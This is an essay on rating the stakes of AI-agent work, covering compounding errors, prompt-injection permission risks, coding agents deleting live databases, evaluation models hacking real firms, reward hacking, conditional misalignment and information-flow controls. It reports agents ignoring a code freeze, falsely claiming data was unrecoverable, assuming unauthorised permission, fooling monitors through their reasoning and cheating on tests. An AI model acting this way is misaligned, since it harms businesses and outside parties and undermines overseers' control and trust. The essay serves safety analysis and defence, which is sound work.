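Suppose an agent is tidying a company's customer records and merges the records of two people who share a name. Editing a record is easy to undo, so the action is rated low-stakes. A hundred steps later, the agent emails one customer the other's invoices. In a check, that email would look like ordinary invoices going to an address on file. This is the problem of upstream errors again, but within a single job and with nobody reading the record before the agent uses it.

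If each step has a chance *e* of corrupting something that later steps rely on, the chance of at least one such error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, this comes to about 18%. With 1,000 steps it is 63%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent that misreads a date format will misread it in every file. In the most extreme case, one job in a thousand goes wrong at all 200 steps and the rest are perfect. The error rate per step is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of jobs contain an error. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance that a 200-step job contains at least one is between 0.1% and 20%.

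The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for this kind of error, and the rate must vary a lot between agents and jobs.

The six security agencies describe how such errors could spread when several agents work together. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw makes agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce made-up results, which other agents accept as true.

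An action-level check is poorly suited to stopping this, because the step that does the damage is reasonable given the information in the record. Checking the work at intervals helps more. If a check caught 90% of these errors before later steps relied on them, the 18% would fall to about 2%. Limiting jobs to 20 steps would also bring the figure for each job down to 2%, but ten short jobs in a row are no safer than one long one unless someone checks the work between them. An access-level limit could contain the damage from errors, though it wouldn't make them rarer. For example, the agent could work on a copy of the records, and a person could compare the copy with the original before replacing the original.

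Harm can also accumulate without any error spreading. A rule that lets an agent refund $20 without approval also lets it do so a thousand times, costing the company $20,000, because the rule applies to each refund separately. A cap on total refunds per job or per day would prevent this, and it's easy to enforce because it only requires adding up the refunds.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

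An AI office assistant might be able to read its user's private files, read emails and web pages from strangers, and send messages. Each permission seems acceptable on its own. With all three, however, the agent may mistake a stranger's text for an instruction and send out private information. Removing any one of the permissions would prevent this kind of leak.

Rating an agent's permissions separately misses the danger that comes from combining them. Rating every combination isn't practical, since an agent with 20 tools has 1,140 possible groups of three. It is easier to label each tool by whether it exposes private data, brings in outside content or sends information out, and then look for agents whose tools together have all three labels.

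The agencies' procurement scenario shows how much power a minor component can acquire. An organisation lets an agent manage purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output.

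An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses gains the agent's powers and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

The tool's purpose was low-risk, but a rating based on purpose alone would have missed what the tool was connected to. The stakes also rose after the only review, as other agents began to trust the purchasing agent, though nobody had changed its permissions.

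A task-level rule might have kept the agent out of purchasing, if anyone had rated purchasing as high-stakes. An action-level rule that sent every payment to a person would have given someone a chance to stop the fraud. But the request would have looked routine and come from a trusted agent, and people tend to approve such requests. An access-level limit depends less on people being alert. If the agent that corresponded with suppliers had not been able to pay them, compromising its tools wouldn't have let the attacker pay anyone.

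The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of separation, with different agents for different functions and strict controls where one agent hands work to another. They also recommend making high-impact permissions temporary and checking an agent's authority at each request. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup, which lets an attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

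These scenarios are hypothetical, and separating the permissions limits what an agent can do. An assistant that answers email needs all three, because it has to read strangers' messages, know something about its user and send replies. For such an agent, the organisation could require approval for messages to new recipients, or track which data came from outside and restrict what the agent does with it.

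Limits on an agent's own access can also fail if a person supplies the missing permission. Bonifield (2026) reported in The Verge that an AI agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate technical advice that led to staff having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". Almost anyone would put answering a technical question on an internal forum in the lowest tier. The exposure followed from what people did with the agent's advice, so limiting the agent's access wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, though a check on the change to data access might have.

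### The same command in a different place

Developers usually keep a test copy of their software (often called a staging or development environment) separate from the live version that customers use. They routinely wipe the test database, and may do so several times a day. The same command in the live system can close a business for the afternoon. An action's tier therefore depends on which environment the agent is working in, and both people and agents can be wrong about that.

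#### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

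The test and live versions of the app shared a database, SaaStr says. The users had assumed that the test version had its own, so they misjudged the stakes before the agent did anything. They were unknowingly letting it experiment on real data.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes but not make them.

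The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the test environment when it had a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting stored data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The data belonged to the live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

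PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. When Crane asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

Railway's explanation is more useful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a stored access token that covered everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Customers also had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the company's website, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

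So whether the deletion could be undone depended on the route used. Someone who rated "delete a storage volume" from experience with the website would have put it in too low a tier. Railway's change then made the action less dangerous for every customer, even though it didn't make any agent more careful.

A task-level rule would probably have missed both deletions, since building an app and fixing a test environment seem like suitable jobs for an agent. A working action-level check could have caught them, because nobody had asked for either deletion and most schemes treat deleting data as dangerous. But the check might have let the command through if it had misidentified the live database as a test one. Access-level limits would have been the most reliable. Separate databases in the first case and a token restricted to the test environment in the second would have kept both agents from reaching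 the live data, even if they misread the situation.

#### Tests that reached real companies

The most thorough evidence of agents misjudging their surroundings comes from Anthropic's safety testing. Before releasing a model, the company tests how well the model can hack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The exercise is supposed to run on a sealed network.

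On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had entered the systems of three real organisations during these evaluations. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, gave them access. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four incidents took place in seven test runs.

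| Model | How it interpreted the real systems | What it did | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | 66% |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | 7% |
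| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside system and read one person's details | Not reported |

People had misjudged the stakes first. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that a test containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk". Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that its public models have, in order to measure what the models could do. Doing so was safe only if the network was sealed, so one wrong belief undermined several protections. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed anything.

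At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think the systems were simulated. It revised that view in September. Mythos 5 was able to tell real systems from simulated ones, but it seldom did so while pursuing the task. When researchers showed it each piece of evidence by itself, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, its written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

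Better evidence didn't necessarily change what Mythos 5 did. Researchers replayed the moment before it committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when it received an explicit message that it was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to do the same thing.

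Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It generally recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. It answered yes three-quarters of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

The research model looks best because it stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

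These results strengthen the case against letting an agent rate its own actions, because they suggest it tends to misread its surroundings in ways that let it finish the job. A checker that reads the agent's reasoning can pick up the same bias. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. That supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the model that checks actions in auto mode.

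Even so, auto mode would have done little about the research model. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like a normal exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. An action-level check depends on correct information about where the action is happening, and auto mode would have had the same wrong information as everyone else.

A clearer description of the task might have helped more. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were part of the exercise. But agents seem to follow instructions less reliably as they keep working. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. In a job as long as this one,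 which took nearly 1,900 actions, a rule written at the start may have little effect by the end.

Anthropic believes that a properly sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. That is very plausible, but sealing a network is harder than it sounds. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

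Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, in a statement that the programmer Willison quotes from a news report in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted on Willison's blog (2026).

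People's mistakes aren't independent either. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, each company trusted the same supplier, Irregular, to seal its tests, so all three could be wrong for the same reason.

This can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. Anyone who gives a model such access has to rely on its judgement, check each action, or set a narrower limit on which sites it can reach.

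### How often this happens

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that nearly all agent work ends without an incident. Anthropic found the first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work, and found only the four known incidents at that level of severity. The data was restored after both database deletions. Railway also points out that customers' agents had been building on its platform for some time.

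These figures suggest that the worst incidents are rare, but they don't give a rate for ordinary use. Many of the 481 million transcripts presumably came from agents that had no way to reach a real system. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access and then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, so it may have missed some cases. The scan also wasn't designed to count smaller harms, such as a corrupted customer record. No comparable count exists for customers' agents. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

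A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in some circumstances, such as when an agent can't finish its task within the rules. In simulated hacking exercises that Anthropic built to be unsolvable within the rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. For other technical work, such as software and data engineering, Anthropic set tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

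These percentages are probably higher than in real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were often right that the setting was fake. They are still some evidence that newer models behave better. The chance of an incident can be estimated by multiplying how often an agent meets an impossible task with a dangerous way out by how often it then takes that way out. If the first rate is one in 100,000 jobs and the second is 80%, an organisation will see fewer than one incident per 100,000 jobs on average. If it gives the same agent more credentials and vaguer instructions, the first rate could rise sharply without any change in the agent.

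Most jobs end well, so a safeguard that interrupts every job mostly delays harmless work. Many limits on what an agent can access are less disruptive. A separate test database, a token with narrow permissions and a 48-hour delay on deletions take some work to set up, but they rarely interfere with work afterward. Someone still has to confirm that these limits are in place. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet connection, and it now lists checking every possible connection before a test begins among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

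## Whether a clean record on low-stakes tasks justifies higher ones

An organisation that limits what an agent can access will eventually want to give it more to do. It usually plans to start the agent on low-stakes tasks and move it to higher-stakes ones if nothing goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour this approach, but also want continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role and when to reduce it.

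Starting an AI on low-stakes tasks limits the damage from its early mistakes, even if its record there turns out to predict little. Moving it to higher-stakes tasks is harder to justify because that decision relies on the record to predict how the AI will behave. Success on the low-stakes tasks has to be evidence both that the AI can do the higher-stakes ones and that it will follow the rules while doing them.

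### How much a clean record proves

In the 1990s some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than 30.

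The rule is easy to derive. If each task fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tasks in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the failure rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time, so

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After 3,000 clean tasks, an organisation can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do.

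| Clean tasks | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected cost per task if a failure costs $50 | Expected cost per task if a failure costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 cents | $100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 cents | $10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | Almost nothing | $1 |

These are worst cases within the 95% limit, and the true rate may be much lower, but a company with 3,000 clean tasks can't tell whether it is. At 3,000 tasks a month, the company would need more than 800 years to reach the last row.

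Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a type of car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. Strong prior evidence reduces this distance, but someone who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles.

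Bishop and colleagues suggest asking only how much further the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level. A safe record then justifies a limited amount of further operation. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in the next 50 tasks. A company might accept that risk but not the much larger risk over the next 1,000, so it should expand the agent's work slowly, even within the same tier.

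### Which tasks count towards the record

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/*n* rule but tells readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. This is a serious weakness of promotion schemes, because organisations check low-stakes tasks least.

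The tasks also have to be independent. If an agent writes 3,000 letters from 60 templates and any mistake comes from the template, the company has run only 60 independent tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%.

Most importantly, the new tasks have to resemble the old ones. Suppose an agent has handled 3,000 small refunds, including 30 attempts at fraud, all of which it refused. The company now wants it to approve large payments to suppliers, where stopping fraud is most of the job. Only the 30 fraud cases are relevant, and with so few, the agent might still miss as many as one fraud in ten. Even that estimate assumes that people who try to steal $20,000 are no more skilful than people who try to steal $20.

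Experience in one setting can still provide some evidence about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for self-driving cars, starting from 80% confidence that a car is safe enough in a new setting. After 200 clean runs there, the confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, so each old run adds about a quarter as much as each new one. This was a favourable case because difficult situations were less common in the new setting, whereas an agent that moves up a tier will often face more of them.

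After an update to its model, instructions or tools, an agent may also no longer resemble the one that earned the clean record, even if the tasks stay the same. Companies replace their models often, so much of an agent's record may stop applying before it has done enough work to qualify for higher-stakes tasks.

### What bad conduct on small tasks reveals

An agent that can do a job properly may still break the rules. Researchers have studied whether such misconduct spreads from one kind of task to another, mostly by looking at reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to get a good score. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

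In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of harmless cheating and then tested them in other settings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) cite this work as one of several cases in which narrow training made a model more broadly misaligned, so that it behaved in harmful ways that were absent from its training data.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They trained models by rewarding them for success on coding tasks whose graders could be fooled. Models that learned to cheat also tried to undermine oversight and cooperated with malicious actors in later tests. The most reliable remedy the researchers tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model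 still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop the wider misconduct.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so honest solutions failed. By the end of training, the models cheated almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations. In one, a model acting as a trading assistant could get its role expanded by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. Models that had received the inoculation prompt cheated too, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny used only one base model and one set of problems.

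At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models and got less consistent results, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most versions of the training. But even in the runs with the most extreme misconduct, the models misbehaved in only about 4% to 6% of tests on average, and the largest model hardly got worse. According to Jose and Stastny, the inoculation prompt made no measurable difference in these experiments.

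All these models changed because of training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents could learn to cheat by seeing it, without further training. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that contained one faulty test. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

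When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid then gave some agents a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy:

| What the agent brought to the new problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated after no such example |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 70% | 32% |
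| Only the first agent's written notes | 39% | 32% |

The cheating habit carried over, but mainly within a conversation. A company that catches an agent cheating should therefore end the session instead of only correcting the agent. Rejecting the work isn't enough to stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats cheated anyway.

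Misconduct on a trivial task is therefore a useful warning. It doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous, since the inoculated models cheated constantly and were otherwise well behaved. But an organisation can discover it at low stakes with little harm, and then has a good reason to postpone giving the agent higher-stakes tasks until it understands the cause.

### What good conduct on small tasks leaves open

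Vaid's results also show how little a clean record can mean. In one experiment, agents worked in networks of 256, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule on their second problem. By the 3/*n* rule, that suggests a cheating rate below 0.1%. Yet the same model cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. The 3,055 agents weren't independent, since they shared networks and problems, but more importantly, their record applies only to conditions like those they worked under.

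The difference in conditions can be very small. When the instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated when working in teams with no earlier work to look at.

Some models were much more reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a way to cheat that would be accepted. This is better evidence than 84 clean tasks with no opportunity to cheat, but the model could still have a cheating rate of up to about 3.6%. Vaid tested only programming problems, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave with a company's money.

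Training can also leave misconduct that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. Asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the question included "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on a mix of computer code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With 20% flawed code in the mix, the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

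These experiments were small, and nobody would deliberately train an office assistant on poisonous recipes. But a company could easily give an agent thousands of low-tier tasks without ever including the cue that triggers its misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues found that further training on good behaviour, and inoculation prompts, could also leave a model with this kind of hidden misconduct.

Larger stakes could make a model more careful. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. As the average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious, while two smaller models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5, one of the four, would give up about 5% of the average value to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest.

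This shift is mildly reassuring, but the money was imaginary, and being cautious about gambles isn't the same as obeying rules. Caution can also be a fault, as in Mikaelson and colleagues' example of a fund manager who tries a model on a small sum and then finds it too timid with the whole portfolio. Whether the shift is welcome or not, behavior at $10 was a poor guide to behavior at $10 million.

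Bad conduct in a low-stakes trial is stronger evidence about an agent than good conduct. Suppose half of all agents are sound and half are unsound, meaning they would misbehave in a high-stakes job. During the trial, 1% of the sound agents and 20% of the unsound ones do something wrong. An agent that misbehaves then has a 95% chance of being unsound, up from 50%, while one that behaves well still has a 45% chance. Longer or more varied trials would help if they gave unsound agents more occasions to misbehave, but they would not expose an agent that misbehaves only when it has access to something valuable.

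### Better evidence for promotion

The most direct evidence comes from high-stakes cases. An organisation can run the AI on real ones and collect this evidence without taking the risk, as long as it doesn't act on the output.

A company that wants an agent to approve payments to suppliers could first have it recommend whether to pay each request for a few months, while staff decide as usual without seeing the recommendations. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the agent then examines each disagreement. The reviewer should also check a random sample of agreements, because the agent and the staff may make the same mistake.

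Real cases alone may not be enough, because if two requests in 1,000 are fraudulent, 3,000 requests will contain only about six frauds. The company should add realistic imitation frauds. If the agent catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate for frauds of that kind is probably below 1%. Some of the imitation cases should also test whether the agent follows the rules under pressure, for example by giving it a payment it can't complete within the rules, or a record in which another agent broke them and got away with it. Vaid likewise recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work.

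Trial runs cost money and leave some risks untested. The company pays for the work twice, though its staff stay in practice. When an agent takes many steps, the later ones depend on the results of earlier ones, so the company has to build a copy of its systems for the trial. It also has to make sure that the copy is sealed, which the developers whose tests reached real companies in 2026 had not done. Models may behave differently in a trial that shows signs of being a test, so the trial should look as much like normal work as possible. A trial also doesn't show how staff will behave once they start relying on the agent, because they never see its answers during it.

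After a good trial, the company could expand the agent's authority in small steps, perhaps starting with payments under $1,000 and a daily limit. The company should decide beforehand which failures would make it withdraw that authority, because people used to the time savings will be tempted to excuse a failure.

No practical trial can justify promotion where a single failure would be catastrophic. Civil aviation requires some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which by the 3/*n* rule would take three billion clean hours to demonstrate. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators don't ask for statistical proof that software meets this target, and rely instead on evidence that the makers followed strict development practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good engineering and for independent checks, including statistical tests.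 Such tests are more feasible for a nuclear plant because several different layers of protection stand between a fault and an accident, so no single system has to be almost perfect. An AI agent with direct control over something irreplaceable has no such layers unless the organisation builds them.

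## Rating a task by the decisions that depend on it

An organisation can protect a serious decision only if it knows which tasks the decision depends on. Most tiering schemes don't record this because they rate each task in isolation. The main remedy is to rate a task by both the harm it could do directly and the decisions that depend on its output.

### The inheritance rule

Under an inheritance rule, a task takes the highest tier of any decision that uses its output, unless an independent check would catch its errors. Number the tiers so that a higher number means higher stakes. Let *S(x)* be the tier that task *x* would get from its own stakes, and let *D(x)* be all the later tasks and decisions that use its output without such a check. The tier of the task is then

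*T(x)* = max { *S(x)*, *T(d)* for every *d* in *D(x)* }

The same rule applies to a chain of tasks, so if one task is in a high tier, the earlier tasks it depends on are too. Suppose one model transcribes a patient's phone call, another summarises the transcript, and a doctor chooses a treatment from the summary. The choice of treatment is high-stakes, so the summary and the transcript are too. In practice it's easiest to start with the most serious decisions and trace back through the tasks that feed into them.

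One serious use is enough to give a task a high rating. Summarising a patient's letters is high-stakes if one doctor prescribes from the summary, even if forty clerks use it only to find a phone number. This rule ignores the number of minor uses, so the organisation still has to estimate the total harm from tasks in its low tier.

The exception for independent checks needs strict conditions, or it will exempt most of the tasks the rule is meant to cover. The check has to happen before anyone acts on the output and draw on something other than the output. A reviewer who reads only a summary, for example, can't notice what it left out. Someone also has to measure how many errors the check catches.

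The earlier formula for the harm from an upstream error, *s* + *q* × *d*, shows how good the check has to be. If it catches a share *k* of the errors before they reach the decision, the harm becomes

*s* + (1 − *k*) × *q* × *d*

In the earlier example, an error did one unit of harm directly and an average of 10 units through wrong treatments. A check that catches 95% of errors cuts the 10 units to 0.5, so the task can reasonably go back to its own tier. A check that catches half leaves 5 units, so the task should stay in the higher tier.

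When a decision relies on a check, the check has the same stakes rating as the decision. If the decision is high-stakes, a manager who drops the check to save time is making a high-stakes change, even if the work being checked looks clerical.

### How engineers stop faults from spreading

Makers of safety-critical software have worked this way for years. Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, makers assume a failure will happen and assign the software to one of three safety classes based on the harm that could result. Class C is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, class B is for software that could contribute only to lesser injuries, and class A is for the rest.

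Each part of a program inherits the class of the whole. A maker who wants a lower class for one part has to document why, and usually has to show segregation, meaning a separation that stops a fault in that part from affecting the others. Suppose an infusion pump runs its dosing and display code on one processor. A bug in the display code could overwrite the dose in memory, so both belong in class C. If the maker moves the display code to a second processor that shares nothing with the first, that code may qualify for a lower class, as long as nobody relies on the displayed number to set the dose. IMDRF's N12 instead lets a module keep its own category whatever system it joins.

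A new edition of IEC 62304, long in preparation, was still a draft in October, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). It would replace the three classes with two levels by merging B and C. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported in July that the working group had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments and planned a second committee draft. The institute doesn't expect a final draft before 2028, so publication may slip to 2029. Until then, the 2006 standard with its 2015 amendment remains in force.

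The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar rule. If parts with different safety levels sit inside the same component, the maker develops all of them to the highest level unless it can show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one part can't cascade into another and break a safety requirement. The standard describes three ways one part could interfere with another. It might corrupt the other part's memory, delay it by taking up too much processor time, or send it wrong or late information, or none at all.

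Bad information is the main danger when AI does office work. Two programs on separate computers can still interfere with each other if one acts on the other's messages. Similarly, a summarising agent with its own account and server can still affect a doctor who reads its summaries.

ISO 26262 also distinguishes between freedom from interference and full independence, which requires that no single cause can make both parts fail together. If a maker can show that two redundant parts are independent, it may split a requirement at the strictest level, D, between them and develop each to level B. The same distinction applies to AI checks. A second model may run entirely separately from the first and still miss the same errors, because both learned from similar data or perform poorly on bad scans.

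### How banks treat models that feed other models

Banks use thousands of statistical models, and many take their inputs from other models. A model of house prices might feed one that estimates mortgage losses, which might feed the calculation of how much capital the bank needs. Bank supervisors call a model that supplies inputs to another model a feeder model.

Under the British rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, a bank should keep one inventory of all its models that helps it find every direct and indirect dependency between them. If staff adjust the output of a feeder model, they should assess the effect on related models and warn the people who own and use those models. If the adjustment is material, independent validators should examine the feeder model and the related models.

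The inventory should also compare each model's intended use with its actual use. This goes further than medical device law, where a product's class depends mainly on what its maker intends. Someone independent has to reassess each model's tier from time to time, and the information used to assign it.

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies advise banks to assess the risk of all their models together, including shared data and dependencies between models. A bank may do little about a model it considers immaterial, but it should watch for conditions that could make it material later. It should also consider fresh analysis before using a model for a new purpose.

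Neither text states the inheritance rule outright. A model's tier depends partly on how important it is to business decisions. This would normally raise the tier of a model that feeds into others, but a bank could argue for a lower one. The American guidance is also unenforceable, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses an agent to summarise loan applications therefore has to work out its own rules. The banks' inventory is still worth copying, because applying an inheritance rule requires a list of models and who uses them.

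### Keeping untrusted data out of trusted work

Computer scientists approached the same problem from the opposite direction, asking what doubtful data should be allowed to influence. The classic treatment is Kenneth Biba's MITRE report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Military security models of the time aimed to stop secrets from leaking, but Biba wanted to stop bad data and programs from corrupting good ones.

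Biba compared a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect attack to poison in food. To stop indirect attacks, a system has to track both the original source of its data and the path the data took.

Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, gives every process and every piece of data an integrity level *i*. A process *p* may read data *o* only if *i(o)* ≥ *i(p)*, and may change it only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(p)*. If payroll has a higher level than email from strangers, the payroll program can't read that email and the program that handles it can't edit the payroll. Under the more permissive low-water mark policy, a process may read anything, but its level falls to match any lower-level data it reads. Windows Vista used the same basic idea when it ran Internet Explorer at a low integrity level, which was meant to stop an attacker who took over the browser from changing system files.

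Under the inheritance rule, an organisation starts with a decision and works out how reliable its inputs need to be, whereas Biba's method starts with an input and limits what it can affect. If an input isn't reliable enough for a decision, the organisation can either make it more reliable or not use it for that decision.

#### What tracking costs an agent

Several recent systems apply this idea to AI agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once an agent has read untrusted text, such as an email from outside, FIDES treats everything the agent does next as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as bank transfers.

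This would make an agent nearly useless for email, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and book the meeting. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details and passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model.

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on 97 simulated tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test.

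| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
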